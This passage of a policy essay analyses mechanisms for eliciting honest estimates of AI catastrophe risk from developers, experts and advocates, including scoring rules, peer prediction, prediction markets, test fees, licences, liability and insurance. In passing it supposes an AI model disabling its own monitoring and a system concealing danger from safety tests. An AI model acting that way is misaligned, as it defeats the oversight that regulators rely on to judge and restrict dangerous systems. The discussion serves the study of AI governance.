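A catastrophe may also leave nobody alive to be paid for an accurate forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to elicit beliefs that nobody can check. In one of its examples, a manager asks for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The respondent should report zero whatever she believes, because she gets paid only if the firm survives. An expert asked about human extinction has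 the same incentive. The problem is that payment depends on whether the event happens. If a regulator instead scored one report in ten, chosen at random, honest reports would still earn the most.

The decision may also prevent the event, and asking for a conditional probability doesn't fully solve this. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more Covid deaths if the government mandates masks, because governments tend to mandate them when many people are dying. Similarly, the probability of a catastrophe "if the regulator restricts the system" could be higher than "if the regulator allows it", because regulators tend to restrict systems they think are dangerous. Karger and colleagues tell forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes. This clarifies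 the question, but nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy not chosen.

### Scoring nearer events

A regulator can score forecasts of test results and incidents within a year or two, then ask how those events relate to the risk of catastrophe. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) warns that the field has "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and a party with a stake in the decision can exploit the difficulty of finding good ones.

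Suppose the regulator asks a developer how likely outside testers are to catch its model disabling its own monitoring within a year. It also asks how likely a catastrophe is if they do, and if they don't. The developer believes 20%, 20% and 1%, which together imply a prior of

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.

The developer answers the first question honestly, because the regulator will score that answer, but reports 3% and 0.2% for the other two. Together, the three answers imply a prior of 0.76%, below the danger threshold of 1%, and the developer may still earn a perfect reputation for accuracy.

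The extra questions put the developer on record. If the testers catch the model, the developer's own answer implies a 3% chance of catastrophe, and the regulator restricts the system. To avoid that, the developer would have had to say that a model caught disabling its monitoring is more than 99% likely to be harmless, which is harder to defend than the 0.76% figure alone.

Accuracy on nearer events is a poor guide to whose prior to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

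| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
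| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

If a regulator weighted priors by this record, company leaders would get the most weight, although they also have the largest stake in being allowed to release their systems. They were right about how capable AI would become, which is a different question from how dangerous a capable system is. The superforecasters' errors are more directly relevant to danger if their low estimates of it assumed slow progress. A regulator could ask them to revise those estimates now that progress has been fast.

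An advocate who rounds every remote danger up to 1% could still have an excellent forecasting record, even a very long one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 100%, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the quadratic score. The essay opposes restrictions on AI development, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

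AI forecasters may offer estimates from a source with no financial stake in the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts told Alexander that they still trailed top superforecasters on these. A question about the chance of a catastrophe given a test result is conditional. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as humans have. A regulator would still have to check who built the forecaster, since a developer could supply one that favours its own systems.

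Choice-matching is meant to tie the unscored answer to a scored one. It pays each person partly for their own accuracy on a nearer question and partly for the accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer to the distant one. Suppose an engineer believes the danger is above 1% and a serious incident next year has a 30% chance. People who answer "above" forecast 30% for the incident on average, while those who answer "below" forecast 10%. If she answers "below", part of her pay depends on forecasts she considers 20 points too low. With a quadratic score, a scale of $10,000 and half the weight on the group, this costs her $200 on average.

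That loss is small next to most stakes, and an organised camp can avoid it altogether. If everyone in the camp answers "below 1%" but forecasts the incident honestly at 30%, the two groups' forecasts no longer differ, and the camp loses nothing by giving the false answer. Finding a suitable nearer question is also hard. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that used spending on reforestation to check how much people said they would pay for solar panels. Only 54% of people surveyed thought the two rose together, and 25% thought one rose as the other fell.

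### Predicting another panel's median

Reciprocal scoring doesn't depend on the event's outcome. The organiser divides forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. Agreement on any of these answers is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one person in the group always does the modelling, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, agreement on 500 million is the only equilibrium.

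Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that they could check within weeks, on topics such as Covid, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One competed for prizes under the quadratic score, one competed for prizes based on how close their estimates were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and one had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the quadratic score. Lehmann notes that these participants were predicting the estimates of people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves, which gave them more reason to be honest than predicting those of equals would have.

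In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their median forecast of deaths without any new policy was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Agreement between teams therefore doesn't establish accuracy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting estimates that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. None of them had a stake in the policies.

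The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The organisers reported that "Few minds were changed", so the assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same number seems not to hold for AI danger.

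When honest people disagree this much, reciprocal scoring can give a neutral member a reason to misreport. Suppose the regulator scores each of the five panel members against the median of the other four. C believes the probability is 0.8%, but the others' honest reports are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 5%, whose median is 1.25%. If C knows roughly what they think, C does best by reporting 1.25%. The payment therefore raises the panel's median from 0.8% to 1.25%, which leads the regulator to restrict the system. The size of this incentive depends on how the regulator measures distance. With a quadratic prize of $10,000, the change is worth only 20 cents to C, but measuring distance in log-odds would make differences between small probabilities matter more.

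Published results can have a similar effect. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the tournament's medians may anchor later panels, because someone paid to guess another panel's answer can start from the previous panel's answer.

Another problem is that a developer's staff may know things the other panel doesn't. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding a laboratory's unpublished test result. An engineer who knows about a frightening result, and expects the other panel not to, would earn more by ignoring it when forecasting.

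Members who coordinate can be rewarded for shading their reports. Suppose each of the two panels has five members, three of whom want the system released. If all six agree to report 0.1%, both medians are 0.1% and the six collect the full prize, while an honest member who believes 2% gets less. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster with a friend on the other panel could cheat, and suggest keeping the panels anonymous, monitoring members' reasoning and using more than two panels. But members who all work for the same company can guess which answer it would prefer even if the panels are anonymous.

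Drawing the other panel at random from a large pool helps if no camp dominates the pool. A camp with 30% of the pool would have a majority on about 8% of panels of 11, and a camp with 45% would have a majority on 37%.

### Rewarding surprising agreement

In the Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score high. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose experts predict that 20% of them will say the danger is at least 1%, and 30% do. That answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and the majority answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13.

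This encourages honesty when people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who considers the system dangerous will suspect that others have seen similar evidence, so she will expect the answer "dangerous" to be more common than the group predicts. She can therefore expect a good score even if she knows she is in the minority.

A group of experts can also make an answer surprisingly common by secretly agreeing to give it. Suppose 100 experts all predict that 70 will say "below 1%". If everyone answers honestly, 70 do, and both sides score zero. But if ten of the other 30 have a stake in release and say "below 1%" too, the count becomes 80. That answer then scores ln(80/70), or 0.13, and the 20 people who still say otherwise score ln(20/30), or −0.41.

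Researchers have tested the truth serum on people with small incentives to lie. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, respondents said which names they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Paying them for each name they claimed to recognise led them to claim more invented ones, but telling them that honest answers would maximise their score removed almost all of this effect. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation when the vote was hypothetical, and 40% voted for it when the money was real. The truth serum reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it worked only on women and inexperienced respondents.

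Most of these studies didn't explain the formula and told people only that they would do better by answering honestly. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and notes that the claim holds only if everyone else is honest too. The method may work in a survey of strangers, but a panel on AI danger would probably include someone who could read the formula and tell the others. The theory behind the formula also assumes that respondents share a prior, but the regulator is consulting the panel because its members' priors differ.

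Peer prediction, a related method, pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Suppose two inspectors separately run the imaginary test from the running example on the same system. The test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, and everyone agrees on a 10% prior that the system is dangerous. An inspector who sees a flag should expect the other to see one with 62% probability, while an inspector who sees a pass should expect it with 6% probability. The regulator converts each inspector's report into the matching probability and scores it with a quadratic rule that has a maximum of 1. If the other inspector is honest, an inspector who sees a flag expects a score of 0.76 for reporting it and 0.45 for reporting a pass.

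The inspectors could also agree on an answer before running the test.

| What both inspectors do | Average score for each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.92 |
| Always report a pass | 0.996 |
| Always report a flag | 0.85 |

When danger is rare, the easiest way to agree is to say that everything is safe. In this example, the payment rewards inspectors who conspire to favour release and penalises those who conspire to favour restriction. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more honest. The repeated rounds made coordination unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort.

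Later designs pay people the most when they all answer honestly, rather than coordinating on some other way of answering, but they generally require each person to answer several similar questions. A regulator may have only one system to ask about. Even with enough questions, these designs account only for the regulator's payments, so a camp that gains $1 billion from the system's release can still prefer a false answer.

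Peer methods work because people who have seen evidence about the same system tend to give related answers. A shared stake in the decision also produces related answers, and the payment formula can't distinguish the two causes. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that handles incentives from outside the mechanism. Lehmann notes that respondents who care about the decision need different mechanisms.

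His review does include a newer model, the "peer betting" of Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), that allows for such incentives. People answer a yes-or-no question by betting on how others will answer. In the model, larger payments make people more truthful even when they have a reason to lie, although that reason also makes them put less effort into finding the answer. In one experiment, participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from it. Those paid by peer betting did more of these tasks than those on a fixed fee, but fewer than those paid for the right answer. In another experiment, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking safety guidance on infectious disease. These results are encouraging about effort and embarrassment, but they don't show what happens when a group agrees on a false answer in advance.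 A larger payment could make that agreement more profitable.

### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the missing outcome with a later, better-informed forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last k people receive a flat fee, and everyone else gets paid for moving the forecast towards the final one. If someone changes the forecast from q to q′ and the final forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

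r · ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)).

With a scale of $10,000, someone who raises the forecast from 2% to 5% earns $258 if the market closes at 6% and loses $216 if it closes at 1%.

Later forecasters bring their own information, and with enough of them, any one person's influence on the final forecast fades. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that people earn nothing if they all repeat the same number. The proof assumes that people share a prior, have independent evidence and care only about the payment. The researchers leave experiments to future work. The closest case in Lehmann's review is a market on whether psychology studies would replicate, which the organisers settled using its final prices because the replications took too long. This case provides little evidence about honesty because the traders had expected the organisers to use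 the replication results.

A camp can try to control the closing forecast. A member who lowers the forecast from 2% to 0.5% earns $82 if later members keep it there until the market closes, and loses $128 if others return it to 2%. That loss hardly matters to someone with a large stake in release. The flat fee also gives the last forecasters no financial reason to be accurate. If the market has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast and the last ten people receive the flat fee, each person has an 18% chance of receiving it.

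Ordinary markets offer some evidence that people can manipulate both how a bet settles and the market's price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short bets on the price of an asset, and finds that people who hold a bet trade the asset itself near the deadline to move the price that settles it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, deliberately moved prices in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A market on AI catastrophe would have no authoritative outside source, and its bets might never settle, whereas traders in the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi studied could expect most bets to settle eventually.

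Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with k trusted people could have them forecast last. People without a stake would then set the closing forecast, and a camp that had pushed the forecast away from their view would lose money. The camp could still mislead them if they took its earlier forecasts as honest evidence. The regulator also needs k such people, and C is the only one on the panel of five.

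### Bets paid in advance

A bet can avoid the problem of collecting after a catastrophe if the sceptic pays first. The worried person receives money now, spends it, and repays a larger amount on an agreed date if the world survives.

Suppose both people want 5% interest a year for waiting, leaving aside any fear of catastrophe. Over ten years, $1,000 then becomes $1,629. A worried person who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe in that time would promise to repay up to $1,629/0.95, or $1,715, because she sees only a 95% chance of having to repay. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% would want at least $1,631 back. Any repayment between those amounts suits both, and the most she would promise and the least the sceptic would accept reveal their beliefs.

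In practice, impatience is hard to distinguish from fear. Someone who sees no danger but wants 5.5% interest would promise up to $1,708, almost as much as the person who puts the danger at 5%. Ordinary loans are also a problem, because a borrower has to repay a bank only if the world survives. If the worried person can borrow at 5% interest, she has no reason to promise a sceptic more than $1,629, however frightened she is. The sceptic also has to trust her to have the money in ten years. He could ask her to set it aside, but then she couldn't spend it before the catastrophe she fears.

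Someone with a stake in the decision can cheaply advertise an exaggerated belief by making a small bet. An advocate who puts the risk at 5% could promise to repay $3,258 for $1,000, which implies that she puts it at 50%. On average, she would pay about $1,470 more in ten years than if she had promised the most that her real belief justifies. A developer that puts the risk at 5% could accept the terms of someone who puts it at 0.1%, at an average cost of about $80 per $1,000. Members of a camp could share these costs, and bets large enough to deter them would raise the problem of repayment.

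The regulator's decision can also affect who wins the bet. If an advocate persuades the regulator to restrict a dangerous system and the restriction prevents a catastrophe, she must repay the sceptic as if her warning had been wrong. An honest advocate who expects to succeed would therefore promise to repay less than her fear of an unrestricted system would justify.

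## Asking developers to stake money instead of stating a number

Anyone can state a 0.1% probability of danger for free, whatever they believe. But if dangerous systems nearly always fail a safety test, it makes sense for a developer to pay $100 million to take it only if the developer sees some chance of passing. A regulator can learn about a developer's belief from its decision to pay. The regulator only has to check whether the developer paid, whereas enforcing a ban on false statements requires proof of what the developer believed.

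### What paying for a trial reveals

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to medicines. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator doesn't. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million, so it runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

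Cutting the false-pass rate, the chance that an ineffective drug passes, from 5% to 0.5% makes the gamble unprofitable again. In general, a company that knows its product fails will stay out if

false-pass rate < cost of the trial / profit from approval.

Companies have many failed drug candidates they could submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same statisticians, cites an estimate that 30,000 candidates are abandoned for every one that enters a final-stage trial.

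The later paper also covers companies that aren't sure what they have. A company that pays for a trial must think its chance of passing is at least the cost divided by the profit. The chance that its drug is ineffective and passes anyway is at most the false-pass rate. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

probability that an approved drug is ineffective ≤ false-pass rate × profit / cost.

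The regulator can use this limit without having a prior or asking for one. The probability on the left is the company's own, though, and a company with a motivated belief may be wrong. Bates and colleagues prove a second version that doesn't rely on anyone's belief. If the companies that enter don't lose money on average as a group, the same limit applies to the expected share of approvals that are ineffective. They find this reassuring for drug companies, which could not stay in business if they kept paying for hopeless trials. It is less reassuring for AI, where investors may fund losses for years. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, according to a report cited by Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

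Even a strict test can fail to deter companies from submitting ineffective drugs if approval is profitable enough. When the US Food and Drug Administration requires two successful trials, a placebo has about a 0.06% chance of passing both. If the trials cost $50 million, submitting a placebo loses $44 million on average when approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million when it is worth $100 billion. Bates and colleagues used simplified versions of the agency's rules, and the later paper notes that lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation also discourage such gambles.

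A company also chooses how much evidence to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) shows that, because of this, a looser pass mark can make a company less likely to pass.

### A $100 million fee for a $10 billion system

Suppose a regulator charges $100 million to test an AI system, and the developer will earn $10 billion if the system passes. To deter a developer that knows its system is dangerous, the test must pass fewer than 1% of dangerous systems. The imaginary test from the running example is far too weak. It passes 10% of them, so the developer could expect to earn $1 billion, before subtracting the $100 million fee.

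Three such tests in a row would pass 0.1% of dangerous systems and 86% of safe ones if the tests' errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a system that conceals a danger from one test may conceal it from all three.

Suppose the regulator nevertheless finds a test that passes 0.5% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones. A developer that is certain its system is dangerous now doesn't pay the fee. But a developer that puts the probability of danger at 99% has a 1.4% chance of passing, worth about $145 million, so it pays. If the system passes, the developer's own probability of danger is still 34%. A developer that pays the fee therefore isn't certain of danger, but its prior may still be high.

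To guarantee that an approved system is at most 1% likely to be dangerous, the formula requires either a false-pass rate of 0.01% with the same fee or a fee of $5 billion with the same test. Measuring a rate that low by the rule of 30 errors would require testing about 300,000 dangerous systems.

The developer must also pay before it knows the result. If it can run the same test privately and the result is repeatable, it will pay only after seeing a pass. It could produce 1,000 variants of a dangerous system and submit one of the five or so that happen to pass, which is much easier with software than with drugs. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the test secret or change it each time.

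### A menu of licences

A regulator can learn more by letting the developer choose how to bet. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a provider of an AI model pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much revenue the provider may earn based on the test results, up to a fixed cap.

Singh and colleagues call a menu obedient if no licence on it pays a non-compliant provider more than the entry fee on average. They call it feasible if every compliant provider can find a licence that pays more than the fee on average. When both conditions hold, non-compliant providers stay out and compliant ones enter.

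For example, suppose a model must refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests. A provider pays $100 million for a licence that starts at the same value. The licence grows by 5% each time the model refuses a test request and loses 95% of its value each time the model helps. For a model that refuses exactly 95% of requests, the average change is

0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1,

so the provider can't expect more than its fee back. A model that refuses 95 requests in a row takes the licence to a cap of $10 billion.

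A less confident provider could choose a licence that grows by 1% and loses 19%. Singh and colleagues assume that cautious providers maximise the expected logarithm of the licence's value. Without the cap, a provider that expected its model to refuse 96% of requests would choose roughly this licence. One that expected 99% would choose a licence that grows by about 4% and loses 80%, so the choice reveals the refusal rate the provider expects.

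Bates and colleagues had already shown that a licence in such a scheme is safe to offer exactly when its payout divided by its fee is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a textbook account of these contracts, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends them to adaptive experiments.

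### Why mixing two bad models defeats some rules

Singh and colleagues prove that a safety rule can have a menu that is both obedient and feasible exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. Each distribution gives the probability of each test result for a particular model, so this set describes models that break the rule, whereas the panel's credal set contained priors.

The set is convex only if it includes every mixture of the distributions in it, so mixing two non-compliant models must never produce a compliant one. It is closed only if it includes its boundary, so a model that refuses exactly 95% of requests must count as failing.

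A rule with two requirements can easily break the first condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 85% of the hacking requests. Another has the reverse rates. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability refuses 92.5% of each kind, and so complies with the rule without improving either model.

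No menu can enforce this rule. An obedient menu pays each of the two models at most the entry fee on average, whichever licence the provider picks. For each licence, the mixture's average payment is midway between theirs, so it can't exceed the fee either. But the mixture complies with the rule, so a feasible menu would have to pay it more than the fee. The regulator must therefore either let in providers that break the rule or keep out some that obey it.

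If the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate any compliant distribution from all of them. A licence that pays more on the compliant side of that boundary satisfies both conditions. The regulator could obtain such a set here by requiring an average refusal rate above 95% across equal numbers of biology and hacking requests. Any mixture of two failing models would then also fail, and every passing model would refuse more than 90% of each kind of request. However, this rule would exclude a model that refuses 93% of both kinds, which the original rule would have allowed.

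Singh and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a provider drew its results at random from three prohibited distributions. One regulator compared the results with each distribution separately and granted a licence, because the mixture matched none of them. Another regulator, which also prohibited mixtures, kept the provider out.

The second experiment used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. With an entry fee of 15 units and a cap of 250, a model trained to resist this shortcut reached the cap, while an ordinarily trained model didn't recover its fee. Almost all the difference came from hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land. In the third experiment, simulated providers had to keep the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions below 60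 percentage points. A provider with a gap of 40 points entered, and one with a gap of exactly 60 stayed out.

The bird experiment suited the theory unusually well, because the regulator built its prohibited set by mixing the model it wanted to exclude with random guesses. A regulator worried about catastrophe would have no such model to start from and might have to use models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. No company risked its own money in any of the experiments.

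### Deposits and liability

A test fee costs the developer money if the system fails the test. To learn what the developer believes about actual harm, the regulator needs the developer to lose money if the harm happens. An assurance bond can do this, because it is a deposit that the developer forfeits if its system causes a catastrophe. Liability works similarly, except that victims have to collect the money afterwards.

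Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion from releasing a system that would cause $1 trillion of damage if it proved dangerous. The developer releases the system whenever the probability it assigns to the system being dangerous, multiplied by what the developer itself would lose in that case, is less than $1 billion.

| What the developer would lose | Highest belief at which it would still release |
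|---|---|
| the full $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $20 billion | 5% |
| $20 billion, with a 50% chance that a court makes it pay | 10% |
| $2 billion | 50% |

A gain of $10 billion would raise each of these beliefs tenfold, and the last developer would release a system even if it were certain the system was dangerous. The regulator would need a deposit of $1 trillion to show that a developer with $10 billion to gain believes the danger is under 1%. Large deposits are also expensive for developers of safe systems. If borrowing costs a developer five percentage points more than its deposit earns, a $20 billion deposit costs it $1 billion a year.

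Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it causes. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes, but Trout (2025) thought a $20 billion liability would not bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though it could bankrupt several start-ups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and he thought it might survive by raising more money. Its planned share sale has since suggested a value of up to $2 trillion, so $20 billion would be a much smaller threat to it now.

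An article in Lawfare proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable when one of them causes catastrophic damage it can't pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give the companies a reason to monitor one another. The company releasing a model would still lose no more than its own assets, so its decision to release would reveal no more than before about how dangerous it believes the model is. Its rivals would have a new reason to object to a dangerous release, but they could also object just to slow a competitor down.

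AI developers in the United States do not yet face a very definite threat of liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that legal experts say existing law may be too weak and that there are few precedents for dividing responsibility between developers and users. As the table shows, liability deters developers less when they are unsure whether a court would make them pay.

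Several proposals would make developers more likely to pay for harm their systems cause. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The strictest of these proposals is a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models would be liable, without proof of a defect, if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. They could not use contracts to pass the cost to other companies. The bill would remove much of the doubt about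 who has to pay, but a developer still couldn't pay more than it has.

### What an insurer's price can reveal

Insurance adds another party, the insurer, who loses money if a stated risk is too low. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance on these grounds. Its model is the car industry, where insurers pay for an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

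But an insurer's price is hard to turn into a probability. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes to cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Insurers charge extra when they have almost no past losses to learn from, so this price doesn't mean they think a catastrophe is 6% to 10% likely.

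Cover may also be unavailable. Trout expects the private market to fail at somewhat more than $500 million, and estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover for any kind of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers, and that larger catastrophes, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, are nearly uninsurable. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up the market.

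Trout, who has since joined a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends in his 2025 article that a few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. He would not let them use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A premium paid to a captive stays within the corporate group, so it is not evidence of what an outsider believes. He also warns that smaller developers might be unable to find insurance if the largest companies could insure themselves this way.

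Since ordinary insurers would probably not offer this much cover, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), suggests that a mutual could also enforce safety standards and review incidents. Its members would understand AI better than most insurers do, and each would lose money if another member's system caused a disaster. But they would all benefit if the public and legislators thought the danger was low, so a regulator should not treat the mutual's prices as a neutral estimate.

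In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. Private insurers would then have little reason to estimate the chance of the worst catastrophes, since the government would pay for them.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Investors put money into a fund that pays out if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them a yearly return for taking the risk. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a return of 10% to 14%. Five laboratories paying about $10 million each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

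AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked an unfamiliar product, or one that would lose money just as their technology shares fell. Even a successful sale leaves the probability unclear. A 12% return could consist of a 2% expected loss plus a 10% premium for bearing the risk, or a 4% expected loss plus an 8% premium. Those premiums are five times and twice the expected loss, and both multiples are within the range that AI Frontiers reports for past catastrophe bonds.

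### When paying says little about danger

A developer can expect its system to pass a test and still worry that the system is dangerous. Suppose it thinks the system has a 99% chance of passing and a 20% chance of being dangerous in a way that no current test can detect. If passing brings in $10 billion, the developer expects to gain about $9.8 billion by paying $100 million for the chance. The regulator learns that the developer expects to pass, but nothing about the 20% chance of undetectable danger.

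The regulator no longer has to ask the developer for a probability, but to set the fee it has to ask for a profit forecast, which the developer has a reason to understate. If a developer that expects $50 billion says $10 billion, and the regulator believes it and charges $100 million for a test with a false-pass rate of 0.5%, submitting a system that the developer knows is dangerous has an expected profit of $250 million before the fee. The regulator could cap the developer's earnings at $10 billion, as a licence in these models does, but it would have to enforce the cap for as long as the system was on sale.

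A fee high enough to deter a large company may exclude a small one. A start-up that expects to earn $80 million from a safe system would not pay $100 million to have it tested. A fee of 1% of expected profit would cost the start-up only $800,000, but the regulator would again have to rely on a forecast from the company paying the fee.

### Advocates have no matching deposit

Developers pay these fees because they want permission to release a system. An advocate who reports a 50% probability of danger isn't asking for anything the regulator can charge for. If the regulator then restricts the system, nobody may ever find out that the report was too high, so it is unclear when the regulator would take the advocate's deposit. In Singh and colleagues' model, only the provider puts money at risk.

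A deposit would therefore affect the two camps on the panel of five differently. If A and B were developers and had to back a low report with money, they could lose a lot of it by understating the danger, while D and E could still report 50% without risking any. This would worsen an existing weakness of the mean, under which a single report of 50% is enough to get a system restricted.

The regulator could stop using reported priors and rely on the fee and the test alone. Advocates would then have no number to exaggerate, but they could argue for a higher fee or a stricter test. Persuading the regulator to raise the fee from $100 million to $5 billion could keep a system off the market as effectively as reporting a high prior. Developers could argue for a lower fee, and neither group would have to pay anything to make its argument.

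A regulator could also let advocates stake money, for example by paying for an additional test of a system they consider dangerous. Suppose an advocate pays $1 million for the imaginary test and receives $17 million if it flags the system. An advocate with no other interest in the result would expect to gain only if they put the chance of danger above about 1%. Many campaign groups couldn't afford this, though, and an advocate's interest in the outcome could distort the decision in the same way as a developer's profit. If a flag also leads to a restriction that the advocate values at $10 million, paying for the test is worthwhile even if they are certain the system is safe, because a 5% chance of a false alarm is worth $1.35 million when a flag is worth $27 million to them.

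## Limiting how far a stated prior can move the decision

A regulator that can't give both camps a reason to report honestly can reduce how much their stated priors affect the decision. In the running example, moving the stated prior from 10% to 0.01% raised the evidence bar about 1,100-fold. Several kinds of rule would shrink that range, but each would also discard some of the information in an honest report.

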